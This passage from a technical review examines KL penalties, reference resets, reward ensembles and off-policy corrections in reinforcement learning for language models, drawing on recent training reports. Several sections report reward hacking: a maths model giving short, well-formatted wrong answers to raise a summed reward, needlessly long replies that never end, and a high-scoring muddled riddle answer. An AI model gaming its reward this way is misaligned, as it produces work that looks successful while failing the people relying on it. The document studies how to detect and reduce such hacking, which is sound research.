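A reference reset replaces the reference policy with the current one, so the penalty starts again from zero. Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on Reddit summaries, using an eight-billion-parameter reward model in place of the true reward. They reported results as win rates against the summaries in the data set.

| Model | GRPO with a fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
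|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The researchers tested whether resets help simply by weakening the penalty. If each round reached its optimum, five rounds at β = 0.3 would end at the same policy as one long run at β = 0.06. With the smaller Pythia model, the two settings had similar proxy rewards after 1,200 steps, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. Lowering β step by step with a fixed reference also helped, but less than resets did.

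This is hard to reconcile with the finding that true reward depends only on the distance from the starting policy. The path the policy takes seems to matter as well. Ackermann and colleagues found that when training continued after the reward had levelled off, the gradient norm fell and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses, so the next round started from a region where the reward model was more reliable. Resetting less often worked better for this reason, but it took many more training steps.

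Resets did not consistently beat an ordinary KL penalty on AlpacaFarm, as the earlier table shows. They also give up the guarantee that the policy stays near the original model, so they help only if each round ends with a policy whose outputs the reward model can still score reliably.

Another remedy is to train several reward models and score each response by their average or lowest score. A response that exploits a flaw in one model may then score poorly on the others. Aouad and colleagues cite studies by Coste and co-authors and by Eisenstein and co-authors as evidence that ensembles reduce over-optimisation. According to the title of the second study, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble does not protect against a mistake that all its members make, and such mistakes are likely when the members learn from the same labels. Ensembles can be combined with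 a KL penalty, since the ensemble changes the score and the penalty limits how far the policy moves to raise it.

### When the two KL limits pull against each other

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the penalty towards the reference and the limit on each update come into conflict. As training moves away from the reference, fewer policies are close to both the reference and the latest behaviour policy, and good ones may lie outside the overlap. They replace the two separate limits with one weighted penalty:

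β [ α KL(π ‖ π_0) + (1 − α) KL(π ‖ π_t) ]

Here π_0 is the starting model, π_t is the current behaviour policy, and α divides the penalty between them. The combined penalty is equivalent to a single KL penalty towards a blend of the two policies, proportional to π_0^α × π_t^(1−α), so the effective reference follows the policy as it improves.

On a task of writing helpful replies, with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge, ordinary PPO beat the starting model 80.9% of the time. PPO with the combined penalty won 88.4%, or 90.4% if it also kept the clip. He and colleagues then derived a simpler algorithm, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR), which trains the model to imitate its own responses with the weight

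(π_0(y)/π_t(y))^α × exp(A(y)/β)

DAR gives more weight to good responses and less to responses that the policy has come to favour far more than the starting model did. With an AI judge as the reward and GPT-4-Turbo as a separate evaluator, DAR's average win rate over the starting model on three tasks was 92.4%, against 85.2% for GRPO. Most of the difference came from summarisation (98.3% against 83.0%), and the two methods had almost the same win rate on harmlessness. With a reward model trained on human preferences, the gains were small. On the MT-Bench chat benchmark, DAR scored 8.54, GRPO 8.43 and the starting model 8.33.

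The account of a conflict is only partly convincing. The limit on each update restricts the policy's speed, not where it can end up. What the new objective changes is the long-run pull of the starting model. If the advantages stayed the same from round to round, repeated updates would converge to

π(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp(A(y)/(αβ))

This is the optimum of an ordinary KL penalty with coefficient αβ, which would be 0.005 in the ablations (α = 0.1, β = 0.05). The combined penalty therefore acts like a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model, with training approaching the optimum in small steps. That may be a good way to train, but it suggests that part of the improvement came from a looser constraint.

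He and colleagues vary β and report that DAR gets more reward for a given KL. However, they measure DAR's KL from the blended reference, which is closer to the policy than the starting model is. The reward also comes from the same judge that trained the policy, so it could not reveal hacking. The win rates from GPT-4-Turbo are better evidence.

In their test of α, performance and response length both increased as α decreased. At α = 0, with no penalty towards the starting model, the policy wrote needlessly long replies, and 8% of them never produced the token that ends a response. A light penalty prevented this reward hacking, but keeping each update small did not.

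### Hacking close to the reference

A policy can sometimes exploit a reward without moving far from the starting model. Best-of-n sampling over-optimises within about 10 nats, well before reinforcement learning does. Gao and colleagues give an example with one of their smaller proxies and the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the proxy and 0.48 with the true reward. The best of 100, at a KL divergence of only 3.6 nats, was a muddled description of a tornado that scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the true reward. Scores for single questions are noisy, and in this case true reward recovered at larger n. But the starting model itself produced the tornado answer, so no penalty based on distance from that model would treat it as very unusual.

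KL is a poor guide to how much reward hacking to expect, especially when comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can accumulate KL through changes unrelated to the reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

Such changes can easily exploit rewards with several parts. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on mathematics with GRPO and an equally weighted sum of three rule-based rewards, for accuracy, format and keeping within a length limit. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.26 to 0.09. The model had switched to short, neatly formatted wrong answers. The format and length rules were much easier to satisfy than the accuracy rule, although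 none of the three was faulty.

A KL penalty of ordinary strength would do little against this if the reference policy already wrote such answers occasionally. As in the earlier example of a flawed checker, the penalty at β = 0.01 would be only a few hundredths of a point, far less than the half point of reward gained in those five steps. The researchers instead changed the reward, shifting weight during training towards whichever part was lagging, unstable or no longer improving. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 55.9% accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% after training with shifting weights. Format compliance was 94% with fixed weights but 70% with shifting ones.

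## Reports from large training runs

The KL penalty remains standard in training on human preferences. Among developers who train large models mainly with verifiers, several have weakened or removed it, and others keep it but replace the reference policy every few hundred steps. Their technical reports explain these choices, but few include a training run that tests them.

Even with learned reward models, the KL penalty has not always been enough to preserve a model's existing abilities. Lambert describes how reinforcement learning made OpenAI's InstructGPT worse on public language benchmarks. The team kept the penalty and added a second term to the objective, which rewarded the model for giving high probability to text from its pretraining corpus.

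### DeepSeek-V3.2

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains how DeepSeek kept GRPO stable over thousands of steps. DeepSeek trained the model on reasoning, agent tasks and human alignment in a single stage. The reward for reasoning and agent tasks combined rule-based scoring, a penalty for length and a reward for keeping to one language. An AI judge scored general tasks, using a separate rubric for each prompt.

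The researchers vary β, the weight of the KL penalty, by domain. They found that a weak penalty or none could improve performance in some domains, such as mathematics. They report this as a practical finding, without figures. It makes sense if the penalty mainly guards against errors in the reward, because a rule that checks mathematical answers makes few errors.

When DeepSeek's researchers do use a penalty, they multiply the K3 estimate by the importance weight π/π_old, a correction that Zhang, Liu and colleagues also proposed. They say that K3 produces large, noisy updates for tokens that have become very unlikely under the policy, and that these updates add up and degrade the model's samples. In the earlier example of a token with a probability of 0.0001 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference, K3's coefficient was about 5,000 in size. If the old policy gave that token a probability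 of 0.01, the correction reduces the coefficient to 0.085. The researchers call the corrected gradient unbiased, which is true for a single token but not for a whole response.

DeepSeek has also changed its formula for the advantage. The formula in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* subtracted the group's mean reward and divided by the standard deviation, while the newer one only subtracts the mean. If one response in eight is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing by it triples the advantages and makes the KL penalty three times weaker relative to the reward for the same β. Without the division, β has the same strength on easy and hard prompts.

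Three further changes deal with off-policy data:

- **Masking.** The trainer ignores the reward signal from a response if its advantage is negative and the average of log(π_old/π) over its tokens exceeds a threshold. These are bad responses that the policy has already moved away from. The KL penalty still applies to them.
- **Fixed expert routing.** The trainer sends each token through the same experts that the generation software chose. DeepSeek's researchers call this crucial for mixture-of-experts models and have done it since an update to DeepSeek-V3.
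- **Fixed sampling mask.** Generation often excludes the least likely tokens and rescales the rest. The trainer excludes the same tokens.

The mask takes π_old from the generation software's records, so it accounts for both staleness and the mismatch between programs. It targets the kind of response that caused the damage in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*. DeepSeek's researchers say that masking helped in some otherwise unstable settings.

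The sampling mask corrects the error caused by excluding tokens during generation, which is separate from errors due to rounding or staleness. If the excluded tokens hold 10% of the probability, a token with probability 0.45 under the full distribution is sampled with probability 0.5. Its importance weight is then 0.9 even if the model's parameters are the same in generation and training, and 100 such tokens give the response a weight of about 0.00003.

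### A run with the penalty and a run without it

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of the penalty in a large model. They trained two mixture-of-experts models, with 1 trillion and 104 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems, starting from base models that had not been fine-tuned on worked examples. Each response received one point for a correct answer and one for the required format. They checked answers with rules at first, then switched to an AI judge with access to the correct answer when the problems became too hard for rules to mark reliably.

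The first stage of training used the K3 estimator with β = 0.0001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest checkpoint every 400 steps. When the 104-billion-parameter model was trained without the KL penalty, the gap between the probabilities computed by the training and generation software kept growing, entropy collapsed, and the reward crashed. With the penalty, the gap stayed small and the reward rose steadily.

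This result suggests that a penalty on distance from the reference can keep a numerical mismatch small even though it doesn't measure that mismatch. The VeXact experiments left this question open because none of their runs had a reference penalty. Tang and colleagues attribute the effect to the penalty limiting the policy's overall drift and stopping entropy from collapsing early. Their plots show one run of each kind at one value of β, so they don't show how reliable the effect is or how strong the penalty needs to be.

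It is surprising that such a small β made the difference, because advantages in these runs are about 1 in size, while the penalty's coefficient is at most 0.0001 for a token that the policy uses more than the reference does. The coefficient becomes as large as the advantage only when the policy has made a token about 10,000 times less likely than it is under the reference, so the penalty may have worked mainly by preventing the policy from abandoning tokens completely. Even a weak penalty can also add up over training, because it always pulls towards the reference, whereas the rewards push the same token in different directions on different responses.

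Resetting the reference weakens the long-term constraint further. The larger model trained for about 3,600 steps in this stage, so its reference changed about nine times. Tang and colleagues say that resets, which ProRL also uses, keep the reference relevant as the policy improves, but they don't compare runs with and without resets.

A second comparison on the smaller model tested different importance weights. With a standard ratio that did not account for the difference between the two programs, training collapsed within about 800 steps. IcePop, which filters out extreme mismatches, delayed the collapse until about step 2,700. Training remained stable when the weight was the trainer's current probability divided by the probability recorded at generation, capped at 5.

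The VeXact study also tested recorded probabilities, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. Tang and colleagues' recipe differs in several ways that could explain this. It keeps every token and caps its weight, whereas the VeXact runs used PPO's clip, which removes the gradient of some tokens. It also computes the attention softmax and the output layer in 32-bit precision and includes the KL penalty.

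### Why the same team later dropped the penalty

After the first stage, Tang and colleagues had a model that solved hard problems but wrote very long responses, and the gap between the two programs had grown again. They collected the model's shortest correct solutions, had the model cut redundant passages from them, and trained the original base model to imitate the shortened solutions. The gap was much smaller in the new model. This supports the claim in *Beyond Precision* that the size of the gap depends on the weights that training has produced.

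They then resumed reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, reasoning that the penalty would only restrict a model that already had a strong starting point. Training was stable. Accuracy on AIME 2026 was 84.2% after the first stage, 88.1% after imitation and 92.5% after the second stage.

The researchers also changed how they calculate the loss in the second stage, so that stage does not show that the penalty had become unnecessary. In the first stage, every token counted equally, which gave long responses more influence. In the second, they divided each response's loss by its length. On the smaller model, this change alone had kept response length flat. Numerical errors accumulate less in shorter responses, so the new loss may have had some of the effect that the penalty had before.

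The first stage also produced a failure that neither the penalty nor the importance weights address. Under an early version of the format rule, the model gave its answer and then added garbled text without stopping. Responses became much longer while the reward stayed flat. The researchers fixed this by adding a requirement to the rule that the response end after the answer.

### Recipes without a reference penalty

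DAPO is the best-known recipe without a reference penalty. Verma (2026) writes in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that DAPO's developers reported a higher AIME score than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's in half as many steps, while their plain GRPO baseline scored far lower and collapsed. DAPO also raises the upper clipping limit and changes how it samples prompts, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of removing the penalty.

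Tang and colleagues compared DAPO with GRPO and other algorithms on their 104-billion-parameter model. DAPO learned faster than GRPO but was less stable. CISPO, which caps importance weights and keeps the gradient of every token, learned even faster and was even less stable. The algorithms differed only in how they calculated the policy gradient, so the result reflects DAPO's clipping, not its lack of a KL penalty.

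*AgentOmnia* (2026), which presents a model for agent tasks, removes the KL term from GRPO to get as much improvement as possible from training. It keeps PPO's clip, uses the probabilities recorded at generation as the denominator of the clipped ratio, and makes the trainer use the experts chosen at generation, as DeepSeek does. It reports that this kept training stable, so a reference penalty is not the only way to stabilise a large model's training with recorded probabilities.

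*LongCat-Next* (2026), from Meituan's LongCat team, describes training a model that handles text, images and audio as tokens. The published reinforcement learning objective has a clip but no KL penalty. When the team trained the model on questions about images, its entropy rose until it wrote garbled text, whereas entropy collapsed in Tang and colleagues' run.

The failures were traced to a few tokens in a response, and often to a single one. Such a token could have a probability above 0.4 in the generation software and only 0.01 in the training software, while the probabilities of the other tokens differed by about 0.001. Text that followed the bad token was unreliable too. Training on these responses made unlikely tokens more likely, which produced more garbled responses in the next batch.

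Truncated importance weights delayed the failure by only a few steps, perhaps because they correct each token separately. If a token was sampled with probability 0.4 and the model being trained gives it 0.01, its importance weight is 0.025, which almost removes it from the update. But the tokens after it can still get full weight, as they did in the experiments with stale data.

Averaging the log-ratio over a response also hides a mismatch at a single token. In a response of 1,000 tokens, one token with this mismatch adds only 0.004 to the average. DeepSeek's mask uses such an average, so it would probably not exclude the response unless its threshold were extremely low.

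The LongCat team therefore discard a whole response if the two probabilities differ by more than a set amount at any token. They also discard responses whose entropy is far above the batch average. With both filters, the reward rose steadily. They don't discuss that the first filter would reduce the share of long responses in the training data, because a longer response is more likely to contain a token that fails the test. If one token in 100,000 fails, the filter removes about 1% of responses with 1,000 tokens and about 10% of those with 10,000.

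The detailed results come from a version built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, much smaller than the 68.5-billion-parameter main model. This version also learned to generate images, using learned reward models and AI judges. The team say that combining several rewards reduced reward hacking. Their main evidence is that its score on the GenEval benchmark rose from 83.9 to 87.3, mostly because the model got better at counts, positions and colours. One of the training rewards measured the same three things, so GenEval is a weak check for reward hacking.

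The table compares the main recipes.

| Model | Date | Reward | KL penalty towards a reference | Handling of off-policy data | Reported instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Rules; AI judge for general tasks | Corrected K3, weak or absent in some domains | Masks bad responses the policy has left behind; fixes routing and sampling mask | Some settings unstable without masking |
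| Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, first stage | July 2026 | Rules, then AI judge with the correct answer | K3, β = 0.0001, reset every 400 steps | Recorded probabilities, weights capped at 5 | Smaller model crashed without the penalty |
| Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, second stage | July 2026 | As above | None | As above | None |
| LongCat-Next, image questions | 2026 | Correctness of answers | None in the printed objective | Discards responses with one large mismatch or high entropy | Entropy explosion before filtering |

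### Routers that drift

Mixture-of-experts models can also fail in ways that a penalty on outputs may not detect. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) compares two runs of Xiaomi's larger model that differ only in whether training could change the router, the component that assigns tokens to experts.

| Measure of expert load | Start | Trainable router, after 20 steps | Frozen router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busiest expert, relative to the average | 6 times | 16 times | about 5.5 times |
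| Experts with less than a tenth of the average load | 0.5% | 22% | about 1% |

The researchers then restored the router's original weights in the model from step 20 and left everything else unchanged. The load became balanced again, and benchmark scores stayed the same. The router had drifted, but the experts were undamaged. Since the two versions performed equally well, their outputs may have been similar, in which case the KL between them would have been small. A penalty based only on token probabilities would then do little to prevent the router from drifting.

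Xiaomi's researchers froze the router for the rest of training. DeepSeek's method is less restrictive, because it fixes the route of each stored response but lets the router keep learning. It would keep the two programs consistent but might not prevent the load from becoming uneven.

### DeepSeek-V4: KL as the objective

DeepSeek's next model uses KL in a different role. The researchers still train separate specialists with GRPO, with settings close to those of earlier models. But in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) they replace the final mixed stage of reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. The final model writes responses, and training reduces the sum

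Σ_i w_i KL(π ‖ π_i)

where π_i is a specialist and w_i is its weight. More than ten specialists act as teachers, each for its own domain.

The distillation stage resembles ordinary penalised training, which also minimises a KL divergence to a target. The target in penalised training is the optimal policy π*, which nobody can calculate for a language model. A specialist's probabilities are available for every token, so distillation can train the model directly towards them without comparing the rewards of whole responses. The distillation target also stays fixed.

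Distillation can still be unstable. Earlier work estimated the KL from the sampled token alone and used log(π_i/π) as that token's advantage. DeepSeek's researchers say this made the gradient noisy and often destabilised training. They instead calculate the KL over the entire vocabulary at each position, which removes the noise from sampling one token. For example, suppose the student assigns two tokens probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the teacher assigns each 0.5. The single-token estimate is −0.68 when the first token is sampled and 3.9 when the second is, but the full calculation gives the same gradient in both cases.

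Two engineering choices are also relevant to off-policy data. DeepSeek generates text with 4-bit weights in part of the model and simulates the same rounding in training, so that the generation and training programs stay closer together. When a machine fails partway through a response, the system continues from the saved tokens. Starting again would favour short responses, which are more likely to finish before the next interruption. If each 1,000 tokens carried a 1% risk of interruption, 99% of 1,000-token responses would finish at the first attempt, compared with 74% of 30,000-token responses.

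For tasks without a verifier, the specialists are now trained with the policy itself as the judge, following a rubric, instead of a reward model that outputs a single number. Reinforcement learning improves the policy's judging along with its answers. DeepSeek's researchers report that this makes scores highly robust and needs few human labels. Because the judge and the policy share weights, an error about what makes a good answer could affect both, and detecting it would require a separate judge or human raters.

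### Failures on a small budget

Verma wrote his book to record the failures that papers leave out. His runs used one or a few GPUs and models of up to about 30 billion parameters, and all of them used rewards checked by a program. They were much smaller than the runs above, but he made changes one version at a time and kept the unsuccessful versions.

Several of his own observations match the larger reports. The entropy of a search agent collapsed at step 30, then exploded in the next two versions. In another run, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. He responded to reward hacking in the search agent by making other rewards depend on a correct answer. This changes the reward but does not constrain the distance from the reference model. He also found that compressing the generation model's weights could send tokens to different experts.

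In one report, an evaluation with 36 samples ranked the models in a different order from the same evaluation with 500 samples. At an accuracy of 50%, 36 samples give a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which is large enough to hide the effect of most stabilising changes.

The book also takes claims from published work, including the account of DAPO above, the claim that GSPO prevents collapse in mixture-of-experts models by weighting whole responses, and the Qwen team's report that on-policy distillation matched a leading mathematics score with about a tenth of the computation. His own runs do not confirm these claims at the original scale.

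### Missing comparisons

Of these reports, only Tang and colleagues' compares otherwise similar runs with and without a reference penalty. Large runs are expensive, so developers usually add several safeguards at once and stop experimenting once training is stable. This is a reasonable way to build a model, but it doesn't show which safeguards mattered. Lambert notes that many techniques other than the KL penalty appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next. Developers may drop a technique because it failed or because it was unnecessary in a later set-up.

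Published recipes are also a selected sample, which Verma describes as the small fraction of runs that worked. If removing the KL penalty ruined half of all runs and developers wrote only about finished models, every report on a model trained without the penalty would still describe successful training.

Incident reports have the same limitation. When a deployed or internal model exploits its reward, readers can't tell whether a KL penalty would have helped unless the developer discloses β and has a comparable run with a different value. Without those details, the penalty may have been too weak or absent, or the exploit may have been so close to the reference policy's normal behaviour that no reasonable β would have prevented it.
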